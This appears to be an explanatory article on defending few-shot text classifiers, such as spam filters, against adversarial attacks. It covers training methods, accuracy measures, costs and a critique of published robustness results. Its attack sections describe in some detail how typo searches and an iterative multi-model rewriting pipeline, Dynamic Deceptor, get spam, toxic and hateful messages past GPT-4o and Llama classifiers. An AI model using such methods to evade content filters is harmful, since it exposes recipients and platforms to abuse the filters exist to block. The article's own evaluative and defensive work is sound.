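# The cost of defending few-shot text classifiers against adversarial attacks

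## What is a few-shot text classifier, and how is it attacked?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social platforms use them to find abusive posts. For a long time, building a classifier meant gathering many texts, paying people to label them and training a model on the labelled texts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

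A few-shot text classifier learns to sort texts from a small number of labelled examples, commonly 16 to 64 per class. It starts from a language model, a neural network that has already learned to predict words from a very large amount of text, so the labelled examples only have to adapt the model's existing abilities to the task. The method suits tasks where labels are scarce, or where the task changes faster than anyone can label thousands of texts. Detecting spam and abuse are tasks of this kind, and some people have a reason to evade the filter. They can make small deliberate changes to a message until the classifier mislabels it, even though a human reader would still give it the same label as before. Researchers call the altered message an adversarial example.

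Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, found that unlabelled text, several prompts instead of one, more labelled examples, and a larger model appeared to help against attacks. They warned that each has drawbacks, but only in one paragraph and without figures.

### Two ways to build one

Prompt-based fine-tuning turns classification into filling in a blank. Nookala and colleagues illustrate it with the review "I loved the movie!" The builder adds a short phrase with a gap, called the template, so the model receives "I loved the movie! It was ____." The builder also picks one word for each class, here "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. This mapping is called the verbalizer. The model scores each word as a filler for the gap, and the word with the higher score gives the class.

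Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, turn the scores into a probability. With s(great) and s(terrible) for the two scores, the rule is

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{s(\text{great})}}{e^{s(\text{great})} + e^{s(\text{terrible})}}$$

If the scores are 5 and 2, the probability of "positive" is about 0.95. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct word, which is the word that matches the label a person gave the review. Here the penalty is about 0.05 if the label is positive and about 3 if it is negative. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the K labelled examples in each class.

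The method works with so few examples because it adds no new parameters to the model. Standard fine-tuning adds an output layer whose parameters start out random. For a two-class task and RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters, that layer has 2,048 parameters, and with K = 16 there are 32 examples to learn them from. Gao and colleagues measured 81.4 per cent accuracy with standard fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent with the great/terrible prompt on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

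They also tried worse label words. Accuracy was 92.5 per cent with "good" and "bad", and 91.5 per cent with "cat" and "dog", which have nothing to do with films. Swapping the sensible words, so that "terrible" stood for positive, lowered accuracy to 83.2 per cent and raised the standard deviation across five random draws of training examples from 0.9 points to 6.9. Apparently, training can easily attach an arbitrary word to a class but is less able to reverse a meaning the model has already learned.

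Brown and colleagues used in-context learning, which puts labelled examples, called demonstrations, in the model's input at prediction time and leaves its weights unchanged. For film reviews, the input might contain a dozen reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then the new review without a label. The model continues the pattern, and its next word is the predicted class. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the method as learning during inference, the stage at which a finished model is in use.

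GPT-3, the model Brown and colleagues tested, could take 2,048 tokens of input, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Language models process text in tokens, and providers bill by the token. Later models accept much longer inputs. The meaning of K varies in the older literature. Brown and colleagues use it for the total number of demonstrations, while Gao and colleagues use it for the number of labelled examples per class. The per-class meaning is the relevant one for counting labels in a two-class filter.

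It is not entirely clear what a model gets from its demonstrations. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that the order of the demonstrations strongly affects the prediction, and that a model can still do well when their labels are wrong. So a builder cannot assume that the model will use carefully checked demonstrations as a student would use worked examples.

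### How an attack works

Both kinds of classifier operate on tokens, and an attacker can change the tokens without changing what a person reads. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 small text edits, most of which preserve meaning, and attributes their effect to this change in tokens. A typo or a stray space splits a familiar word into fragments that were rare in the model's training data. In the film-review example, the attacker looks for an edit that closes the gap of 3 between the two scores.

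Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, assembled a human-checked set of such examples, AdvGLUE for short. One of them changes a single character. A review praises a film whose force "seems to bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". With "bybble" in place of "bubble", the prediction went from positive to negative. (Wang and colleagues file typos under word-level changes, since the attack picks out a word and then misspells it.)

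Replacing one whole word can do the same. In another example, the classifier has to judge whether a text about a woman flinging back the left side of her coat to reveal a badge supports or contradicts the claim that her coat covered her knees. It does neither, so the correct answer is "neutral". Replacing "coat" with "sleeve" does not change the correct answer, but it changed the prediction to "contradiction". An attacker can also alter a sentence by adding a meaningless phrase while keeping all the original words. Adding "and true is true" after the statement "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics" changed a correct prediction of "entailment", meaning that the first text supports the second, to "not entailment".

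Attackers can automate the search for these edits. TextBugger, one of the algorithms behind AdvGLUE, identifies the words that matter most to the prediction and then tries typos on them: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, or replacing a letter with a neighbouring key or a look-alike digit. Attackers can also choose the edits without access to the target model. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) describes a way to do this for Polish text. The tester trains a small model on the same task, uses it to identify important words, edits them, and passes the edited text to a large language model. The edits took minimal resources to make and were unexpectedly effective.

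Large language models are therefore also vulnerable. Tran shows twelve cases in which an edit as slight as a doubled space turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The questions are multiple-choice and he chose the cases as illustrations, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) measures the effect of heavier edits. It used GPT-4o to rewrite mathematics problems so that they resembled coding tasks, while a person could still recognise the mathematics. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, classified 93 per cent correctly when the rewriting changed only the vocabulary, 64 per cent when it changed the structure of the problem and 34 per cent when it changed the genre.

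All of this assumes that the edit doesn't change the true label. If an attack turns "I loved the movie" into "I hated the movie", a classifier that answers "negative" is right, and counting that answer as a failure makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Automatic attacks produce many such examples. Wang and colleagues showed each candidate to five annotators and kept it only if at least four agreed on the original label.

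About 90 per cent of the machine-made examples were left out of the final set. Some 60 to 80 per cent were removed before any annotator saw them, because the edit did not work on other models or altered too many words. The annotators then rejected roughly half of the rest, or somewhat more. This breakdown is milder than Wang and colleagues' own summary, which others have repeated, that nine in ten examples change the meaning or mislead people as well as models. Still, the examples the annotators rejected would have been enough to spoil a measurement. Even some of the approved examples are debatable. One asks which strangers have "infected" your life the most, where the original had "influenced".

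For a spam filter, the condition means that the recipient must still understand the offer, because otherwise the spammer gains nothing by getting it delivered.

### Four ways to count the damage

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs the classifier on a test set of 100 messages, attacks each message once without changing its true label, and runs the classifier again on the altered messages.

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
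|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong before the attack | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary messages classified correctly, 90 per cent. Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked messages classified correctly, 63 per cent. The relative drop is the loss in accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or (90 − 63) / 90 = 30 per cent. The attack success rate covers only the 90 messages that the classifier got right before the attack. The attack caused it to misclassify 30 of them, so the rate is 33 per cent.

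The last two figures differ because the attack happened to turn wrong answers into right ones on three messages. The relative drop subtracts these corrections from the new errors, while the attack success rate ignores them. The difference can be much larger than in this table. When Tran swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there", average accuracy barely changed on any model, yet around fifty answers changed on each, so the relative drop alone would have made the edit look harmless.

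The relative drop also makes bad classifiers look better than they are. A program that flips a coin scores 50 per cent on both clean and attacked messages, so its relative drop is zero. Nookala and colleagues rely on the measure because they want to know how far a good result on ordinary text misleads about performance under attack. That is a reasonable question, but the owner of a filter mostly cares how many attacked messages get through, and the relative drop is of little use for that without the two accuracies beside it.

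### What the owner pays, and when

A hypothetical service receives one million messages a day, about twelve a second on average, and sorts each into "allow" or "block". Each message is 100 tokens long. The builder has 128 labelled examples, 64 per class. If the service sends its messages to a commercial language model at an assumed $2 per million input tokens, the 100 million tokens of message text cost $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. Prices vary widely between models, and at 20 cents per million tokens the same text would cost $20 a day. These figures exclude the instructions, demonstrations and one-word answers.

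Defending this filter can raise several kinds of cost, and they fall due at different times.

| Cost | What it covers | When the owner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning text | Finding realistic messages, removing duplicates and private details | Once per collection |
| Labelling | People's time to assign classes and settle disagreements | Once per label |
| Training compute | Hardware time to adjust the weights | Once per version of the model |
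| Inference compute | Hardware time or token fees for classifying | For every message |
| Delay | The wait before a message goes through | For every message |
| Memory | Keeping the model loaded and ready | All day, whatever the traffic |
| Maintenance | Testing, relabelling and retraining as attacks change | At intervals |

At this volume, one-off steps such as training matter less than they may seem to. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, by training only a small set of added parameters. They estimated that training took 2.7 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations and a single prediction took 1.1 × 10¹², for inputs of about 103 tokens. Training therefore took as much computation as about 25,000 predictions, which the message filter makes in about 35 minutes. The training run took half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2 at 2022 prices.

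In-context learning requires no training, but it adds computation to every prediction. With 41 demonstrations in the input, the largest GPT-3 needed 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per prediction, nearly 1,300 times as many as the fine-tuned T0, and was less accurate (66.6 per cent against 72.4). It needed more computation because the demonstrations made the input about 40 times longer and because GPT-3 used about 32 times as much computation per token. Nobody would choose the 2020 GPT-3 today, so the per-token difference no longer matters, but demonstrations still lengthen the input. If each is as long as the message, k demonstrations multiply the computation by roughly k + 1.

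If the filter's operator puts all 128 labelled messages into every input, the model must process 12,900 tokens to classify a 100-token message. At the assumed price, this raises the daily bill from $200 to $25,800. The operator can avoid much of the repeated work by caching (storing) the model's intermediate results for the demonstrations. Caching cut the computation about 41-fold in Liu and colleagues' example, but they calculate that the stored results for 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each would take up more than 144 gigabytes of memory on GPT-3.

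The same defence can be cheap or expensive depending on how the builder made the classifier. If labelling a message takes half a minute, one person can label 128 in about an hour. Gao and colleagues used a development set as large as their training set, so a careful builder may want another 128 labelled messages for choosing settings, which brings the total to about two hours. With fine-tuning, the labels cost nothing more once training is over, whereas with in-context learning, every label included in the input adds to the cost of processing each of the day's million messages. Even adding ten tokens to the instructions, such as a warning to expect misspellings, costs $20 a day, or $7,300 a year.

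## How much do the four measures improve resistance to attack?

A defence is worth using only if it helps the classifier label more attacked messages correctly. Nookala and colleagues tested all four measures in 2023, on models that were small even by that year's standards. Most of their tests used ALBERT-xxlarge, a 235-million-parameter model from 2019 that was trained to fill in blanks in text.

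They trained it on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of tests of English comprehension. SST-2 is the set of film-review sentences from the previous section. In QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question. In RTE and MNLI, it decides whether one text supports another. MNLI counts as two tasks because it has two test sets, a "matched" one with the same kinds of text as the training data and a "mismatched" one with other kinds.

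Nookala and colleagues tested each classifier on ordinary GLUE examples and on altered ones from AdvGLUE. Unlike the 100 hypothetical messages, the examples in the two sets do not pair up one to one, and some AdvGLUE examples have no ordinary counterpart. The results therefore give a relative drop but no attack success rate.

They compared five ways of training the classifier:

- Full fine-tuning uses the whole GLUE training set, from about 2,500 labelled examples for RTE to about 393,000 for MNLI.
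- Classic few-shot fine-tuning adds a new output layer to the model and trains on 64 labelled examples per class.
- LM-BFF, the method of Gao and colleagues, also trains on 64 per class, but with a prompt and with one labelled demonstration per class in each input.
- PET trains a separate model for each of four prompts and combines their predictions.
- iPET trains in three rounds. Between rounds the models assign pseudo-labels to unlabelled text, and the next round trains on that text too.

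For the four few-shot methods, they report averages over five runs. The table gives the averages over the six tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| Classic few-shot fine-tuning | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |

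Nookala and colleagues based their conclusions mainly on the last column. LM-BFF lost a larger share of its accuracy than full fine-tuning did, so they judged plain prompt-based few-shot learning to be less robust. PET and iPET lost a smaller share, so they concluded that using several prompts or unlabelled text reverses this trend. In further tests with LM-BFF, more labelled examples and a larger model also reduced the drop in accuracy.

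The trend was slight to begin with, as LM-BFF and full fine-tuning differ by only 1.6 points in average drop. Nookala and colleagues count four tasks out of six on which LM-BFF did worse than full fine-tuning, but their accuracy figures show only three (SST-2, QQP and RTE). They are right that iPET had a smaller drop than full fine-tuning on five tasks, although the margin on QNLI was 0.1 points.

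The paper then lists the drawbacks of these "obvious solutions". Using unlabelled text requires collecting and cleaning it. Using several prompts requires more training and slows predictions, because several models have to run. Labelling more examples goes against the premise of few-shot learning, and larger models are difficult to deploy.

### Relative drop and accuracy give different rankings

Classic few-shot fine-tuning ranks best in the table by relative drop, but it is also the least accurate method. On RTE it scored 56.9 per cent on ordinary examples, and always answering "entailment" would have scored 52.7 per cent. This left little room for an attack to lower its score, and its drop on RTE was 6.3 per cent, the smallest for any method on any task.

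Nookala and colleagues describe LM-BFF as less robust than classic fine-tuning, though they acknowledge that classic fine-tuning's low accuracy on clean text limits its usefulness. The two methods are about equally accurate on attacked text (51.3 per cent for LM-BFF and 50.9 for classic fine-tuning), and LM-BFF is 15 points more accurate on clean text. On these figures, there seems to be little reason to choose classic fine-tuning.

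PET also looks a little better because of this quirk of the measure. Its relative drop is 9.7 points lower than LM-BFF's. If PET had matched LM-BFF's clean accuracy of 81.4 per cent, its drop would have been 29.7 per cent instead of 27.2. About a quarter of its apparent improvement therefore comes from its lower accuracy on ordinary text.

Full fine-tuning has the highest adversarial accuracy, at 59.3 per cent, followed by iPET and PET, with LM-BFF and classic fine-tuning well behind. iPET scores 6.8 percentage points higher than LM-BFF, and PET 5.9 points higher, but both still misclassify more than 40 per cent of attacked messages.

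A filter's operator also has to consider the ordinary messages, on which PET is 2.8 points less accurate than LM-BFF. Suppose a share s of all messages are attacks and every error does the same harm. PET then makes fewer errors overall only if

$$5.9\,s > 2.8\,(1 - s)$$

which requires attacks to make up at least 32 per cent of the traffic. For iPET, which loses only 0.6 points of clean accuracy, the threshold is about 8 per cent. On SST-2, the task most like a two-class message filter, the thresholds are about 7 per cent for PET and 5 per cent for iPET. They fall further if a missed attack is worse than a mistake on an ordinary message. If it does ten times as much harm, PET's threshold on the six-task average is about 5 per cent.

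### More than one thing changed at a time

The gap between PET and LM-BFF doesn't isolate the value of using several prompts, because the methods differ in other ways. Only LM-BFF puts demonstrations in the input. For SST-2, LM-BFF fills the blank in the prompt with "great" or "terrible", while PET uses "good" or "bad". LM-BFF also combines several predictions for each input, one for each set of demonstrations, so the comparison isn't between one prediction and many.

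LM-BFF also trained for longer than each PET model, 1,000 steps rather than 250, with eight examples per step. On a two-class task with 128 labelled examples, LM-BFF would train on each example about 62 times and a PET model about 16 times. Longer training on so few examples may lead a model to rely on accidental features of them, which an attacker could change.

iPET also leaves out the demonstrations, and Nookala and colleagues again set the training to 250 steps. So the two methods that did well have something in common besides the measures they were meant to test. The missing experiment is a single prompt without demonstrations, trained for 250 steps. If that classifier had also scored about 57 per cent under attack, neither the unlabelled text nor the extra prompts would deserve the credit.

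PET's four prompts for MNLI and QNLI vary little. They consist of two templates that differ only in their quotation marks, each used with two sets of answer words. For RTE, the fourth template as printed contains the first text twice and leaves out the second, which would make the task impossible. That may be a misprint, but RTE is the only task where PET did worse than LM-BFF.

iPET used more labels than the other few-shot methods. Nookala and colleagues drew two sets of 64 examples per class, trained a model on each set, and had each model assign pseudo-labels for the other to train on. Neither model trained directly on the other's labelled examples, but the procedure as a whole could draw on up to 128 per class. For a two-class task that is 256 labels, against 128 for LM-BFF.

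The extra labels could explain a good part of iPET's gain. When Nookala and colleagues gave LM-BFF 128 labels per class, its adversarial accuracy rose by 4.7 points on SST-2 and 4.6 on matched MNLI. iPET's advantage over LM-BFF at 64 labels per class was 11.8 points on SST-2 and 13.2 on matched MNLI. If labels help iPET as much as they help LM-BFF, they account for a third or more of the gain that appears to come from unlabelled text.

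### How firm are the gains?

Wang and colleagues released 738 AdvGLUE examples and kept back a test set of 4,978. The maintainers still do not release the test set, so anyone who wants an official score has to submit a model for them to run. The downloadable copy in TensorFlow's *adv_glue* catalogue has only 148 examples for SST-2, the same number as in the public part.

Nookala and colleagues almost certainly tested the few-shot methods on the public part. They call it a test set in one caption, but in the checklist printed with the published paper they describe their data as standard splits that anyone can download. They also confirm there that they did not report the size of the splits. The scores are consistent with the public part, which has 78 QQP pairs. Five runs would produce 390 answers, and 180 correct answers would give LM-BFF's score of 46.2 per cent.

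The figures for full fine-tuning seem to come from a different source, because they match, task by task, the results that Wang and colleagues published for ALBERT on the hidden part. Nookala and colleagues are therefore probably comparing few-shot methods with full fine-tuning on different examples. This adds noise to the comparison behind the paper's main claim but doesn't invalidate it, because Wang and colleagues divided the material at random.

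The next table shows adversarial accuracy by task. For comparison, it includes results for a program that ignores the text and always gives the most common answer in the public part.

| Task | Public examples | Most common answer | LM-BFF | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 51.4 | 54.1 | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| QQP | 78 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| MNLI, matched | 283 for both versions | 37.8 | 47.1 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
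| MNLI, mismatched | (included above) | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| RTE | 81 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.1 |
| QNLI | 148 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Average | 738 in total | 48.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 58.1 |

Under attack, LM-BFF is barely better than a program that gives the same answer every time. PET and iPET both improve most over LM-BFF on QQP, by about 13 points, but this only brings them level with a program that always answers "not equivalent". Neither method gains anything on RTE, and iPET loses 4 points on QNLI. The improvements on SST-2 and matched MNLI are more convincing, because there both methods clearly beat LM-BFF and the constant answer.

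With so few examples, chance matters a good deal. If a classifier's true accuracy is p and the test has n examples, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 60 per cent on the 148 SST-2 examples, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is about twice that, so the true accuracy could be anywhere between 52 and 68 per cent. For the same score on the 78 QQP examples, the margin is about 11 points either way.

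Averaging over six tasks reduces the uncertainty. The standard error is about 1.9 points for a method's average and about 2.7 points for the difference between two methods, if their errors are independent. Including the variation between training runs, the 95 per cent margin of error for a difference is between 5 and 6 points. The gains of 6.8 and 5.9 points are just larger than this, so they are probably real on average, but the true values could be as low as 1 point or as high as 12. The 1.2-point difference between full fine-tuning and iPET could easily be due to chance.

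Even this margin is approximate. All the methods were tested on the same examples and probably made some of the same mistakes, which makes the difference between them more reliable than the calculation implies. But AdvGLUE sometimes contains several attacks on one original text, and these carry less information than attacks on unrelated texts. For example, Wang and colleagues show a question about the population of the Dutch Republic once with a misspelling and once with a meaningless web link.

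It is also unclear whether the PET row reports the accuracy of PET's combined prediction or the average accuracy of four single-prompt models, one for each of its prompts. Wang and colleagues list the number of public examples for each of SST-2, QQP, QNLI and RTE, so it is possible to check whether a given number of runs could produce a reported average. On these four tasks, five runs could produce every average for LM-BFF and classic fine-tuning but none of PET's, while four runs could produce all of PET's. This is not proof, because the figures are rounded, and Nookala and colleagues write that they evaluated the combined models. But if the row does average single-prompt models, combining prompts cannot explain any of PET's lead over LM-BFF.

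### An attacker who can try again

Wang and colleagues made AdvGLUE's automatic examples by attacking BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models, and kept only those that fooled all three. Nookala and colleagues then tested ALBERT on these examples. Their results show how far ALBERT shares the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa, but not how well it would resist an attacker who can send messages to the defended filter and could look for weaknesses specific to it.

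The filtering shows roughly how much a fixed set leaves out. Wang and colleagues discarded between 41 and 64 per cent of the word-level examples, depending on the task, because they failed to fool the other models, although each had fooled the model it was made for. TextFooler, an algorithm that replaces important words with near-synonyms, fooled the models on 95 per cent of SST-2 sentences, but after all the checks the figure was 9 per cent. About a quarter of the TextFooler examples that fooled all three models passed the remaining checks. If the same share of its other examples had passed those checks, TextFooler would have had a valid attack on about 25 per cent of the sentences.

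Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each rewording of a message has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. Real attempts at the same message are not independent, and some messages will never get through, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than one who guesses blindly.

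AdvGLUE is still much harder than a random sample of attempted attacks, because every automatically generated example in it had already fooled three models. An accuracy of 58 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 42 per cent of attempted attacks would succeed.

Some of the examples are also unlike anything a spammer would write. About 15 per cent of the hidden part comes from human-crafted tests, such as a puzzle about how long Anne would take to clean a house if she worked twice as fast. Fully fine-tuned ALBERT scored 60 to 73 per cent on the different kinds of word-level edit, 49 per cent on meaningless additions and 27 to 46 per cent on the human-crafted tests. Nookala and colleagues report results by task, not by kind of attack, so their averages don't show whether PET and iPET help with misspellings, which matter to a spam filter, or with the mostly irrelevant puzzles.

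Nookala and colleagues used a fixed set because they wanted valid examples. They cite Wang and colleagues' finding that over 90 per cent of automatic attacks were invalid, and argue that human-checked examples allow a fair comparison. The figure overstates the problem, as the previous section explained, but annotators did reject many of the examples they saw, so the argument is still a good one. Nookala and colleagues left attacks aimed at the defended models, with checks on the attacks' validity, to future work.

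Language models have since made such attacks much easier to write. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used language models to attack classifiers built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. The classifiers had instructions but no labelled examples, so they were strictly zero-shot. The attacker could see only the predicted label, not the model's weights or its scores for each class.

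Their stronger attack, Dynamic Deceptor, divides the work among several language-model roles. One explains why the classifier probably gave its answer, another turns that explanation into instructions for changing the message, and a third rewrites the message. A fourth scores how similar the new message is to the original. If the classifier still gives the right answer, or the meaning has changed too much, the process repeats with that result as feedback. Sultana and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of feedback.

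The comparison is with PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase. PromptAttack was run in its strongest version, with its quality filters switched off. The table shows the attack success rates against GPT-4o, in per cent.

| Messages | Dynamic Deceptor | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 52 | 1 |
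| Spam, second collection | 47 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 75 | 0 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 97 | 0 |
| Fake news | 65 | 1 |

A tester who ran only PromptAttack would have concluded that GPT-4o was almost immune. Results were similar for Llama-3-70B, with success rates of 61 to 100 per cent for Dynamic Deceptor and at most about 1 per cent for PromptAttack. Attacks written by GPT-4o also succeeded against a Llama-3-70B classifier 48 to 93 per cent of the time, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model the classifier uses.

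The higher figures are probably too high, because a language model, not a person, judged whether each rewritten message kept its meaning. When Sultana and colleagues read through the results, they found that hateful and toxic posts had often become less aggressive and that some fake news stories had acquired fictional scenarios. If a rewritten post is no longer hateful, it isn't a valid success, and Wang and colleagues paid annotators to remove such cases.

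The spam results are more relevant to a message filter, but in many of the rewritten messages, a placeholder had replaced the suspicious link, phone number or email address. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the real details back. However, they don't report testing the restored messages, which the filter might catch because of those details.

None of these experiments lets an attacker adapt to a classifier trained with PET or iPET. The gains of 6 to 7 points were measured on a fixed set of examples, and they could shrink or disappear against someone who keeps rewriting a message until it gets through. They could also persist, if combining models or training on more varied text leaves the attacker fewer weaknesses to find.

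Rewriting is cheap enough for a spammer to try, because the spammer pays for each new wording only once, however many people receive it. Dynamic Deceptor cost about 7 cents per message with GPT-4o, and a simpler version without the separate explanation and instruction steps cost 1.5 cents. The simpler version did about as well on toxic comments and fake news, but it fooled GPT-4o on only 25 per cent of the spam text messages, compared with 52 per cent for the full version. Sultana and colleagues also tried the successful rewrites from GPT-4o on other classifiers not used in the attack, and between 68 and 100 per cent fooled those as well.

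## What does it cost to add unlabelled data?

Unlabelled text costs little to collect when a service already receives it, as the message filter does with its million messages a day. Nookala and colleagues tested adding unlabelled data with iPET, which trains on pseudo-labelled text. The text doesn't need annotating by hand, but someone has to choose it, clean it and stop the classifier's mistakes from spreading through the pseudo-labels.

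### How iPET works

For a two-class task with 64 labelled examples per class, the procedure is as follows:

1. The builder draws two sets of 128 labelled examples and trains one model on each.
2. Each model assigns pseudo-labels to 256 texts from the pool. The texts go to the other model, whose training set grows from 128 examples to 384.
3. The builder trains both models on the larger sets.
4. The new models label texts for each other again, and the builder trains for a third and last time.

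The training set is supposed to triple each round, so the third round needs 1,152 examples, including 1,024 from the pool. Nookala and colleagues limited the pool to 500 texts, so it runs out in the third round and the training set can reach only 628. The same happens on the three-class task MNLI, which starts from 192 labels and would need 1,536 pseudo-labelled texts by the third round.

When the unlabelled texts run out, the builder can no longer choose which ones to add. In the second round, a builder who needs 256 texts out of 500 can take those the model labels with the most confidence. In the third round, the builder has to add every text, including those whose labels are close to guesses.

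No person has checked the labels on about 80 per cent of the final training set. If the labelling models are as accurate as the final iPET models were on ordinary text, about 33 of the 500 pseudo-labels are wrong for film reviews and about 120 of the 500 for matched MNLI.

Adding unlabelled data with iPET takes little computation. If each model trains for 250 steps per round, two models and three rounds take 1,500 steps, compared with 1,000 for LM-BFF, whose inputs are longer. The owner can deploy just one of the two final models, so that classifying a message takes no extra computation.

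### Why unlabelled data could help

Nookala and colleagues suggest that iPET does better because it trains on more varied text. They also cite work on images by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), who found in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that unlabelled images were almost as useful as labelled ones for training a classifier to resist attack. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently reached the same conclusion in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

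Both groups start from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong about the original input, or the attack may change its prediction. So

$$\text{error under attack} \le \text{error on ordinary inputs} + \text{share of inputs where an attack changes the prediction}$$

Only the first term depends on the correct labels. A tester can estimate the second by altering an input and checking whether the prediction changes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 87 per cent clean accuracy and 46 per cent adversarial accuracy. At most 13 of its 54 points of error under attack come from the first term, so most of the possible improvement is in the second, which needs no labels.

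Carmon and colleagues make the argument precise with a simplified model taken from earlier work. Each input is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simplest version, every number is the label plus random noise:

$$x_j = y + \sigma z_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, d$$

Here each z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise. The noise is so large that one number reveals almost nothing about the label, but many numbers together reveal it. The learner flips the sign of the examples labelled −1, then averages all the examples to get a weight for each of the d numbers. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each of the input's numbers by the matching weight, adds up the products and takes the sign of the total.

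Suppose that n₀ labelled examples are enough to get at least two thirds of ordinary inputs right. An attacker may now shift every number by up to ε, which is less than one half. Each shift is tiny compared with the noise, but the attacker can choose all of them to push the total the wrong way. When the learner has seen few examples, the weights consist mostly of leftover noise, and the attacker can exploit this noise in every one of the d numbers. More examples average it away. The number needed for high adversarial accuracy is, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

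$$n_0 \cdot \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$$

When ε = 0.2 and d is a million times n₀, robust accuracy requires 40 times as many examples as ordinary accuracy. No learning method that uses only labelled examples can avoid this growth.

The extra examples can be unlabelled, however. The learner trains a first classifier on the n₀ labelled examples, uses it to pseudo-label the rest, and averages the pseudo-labelled examples. If a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, they cancel some of the correct ones and leave 1 − 2e of the signal. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the learner can compensate by using roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples as it would need with correct labels. That is 1.6 times as many if 10 per cent of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and 9 times as many if a third are wrong.

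Carmon and colleagues' formal guarantee is more conservative and requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones. The factor comes from the constants in their proofs, so the ratio needed in practice is probably much lower. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for a less noisy version of the model, in which a single labelled example is enough if the number of unlabelled ones grows in proportion to ε²√d.

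It matters whether this result holds for real messages as well as for random numbers. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. It proves that a learner with enough unlabelled examples may need far fewer labels than one trained on labelled data alone. The unlabelled set has to be about as large as the labelled set that would otherwise be needed.

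Unlabelled data brings its full benefit only if some classifier of the chosen kind makes no errors under attack. If the best one has an error rate of η, then with few labels Attias and colleagues can guarantee only about 3η, and they show that no method can guarantee less than about 1.5η. For example, if the best possible filter would misclassify 10 per cent of attacked messages, a filter trained on few labels and a large unlabelled pool is guaranteed only to stay below about 30 per cent. Getting close to 10 per cent may take as many labels as some tasks need without any unlabelled data.

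### Do the image results apply to iPET?

Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 labelled training images. They added 500,000 unlabelled ones. Their method, robust self-training, begins like iPET, by training on the labelled images and then pseudo-labelling the unlabelled ones. Unlike iPET, it ends with a form of adversarial training, in which the program searches for the small change to each image that shifts the prediction most, and the penalty rises with the size of that shift.

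The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and uses the classifier's weights to search for the most damaging change to each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, labelled images only | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Adversarial training, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7 | 62.5 |
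| Ordinary self-training, with the same unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0 |

The second row supports the theory, since the unlabelled images raised accuracy by 7 points under attack and by 5 points on ordinary images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 images raised adversarial accuracy from 75.3 to 86.0 per cent without labels and to 86.4 per cent with labels.

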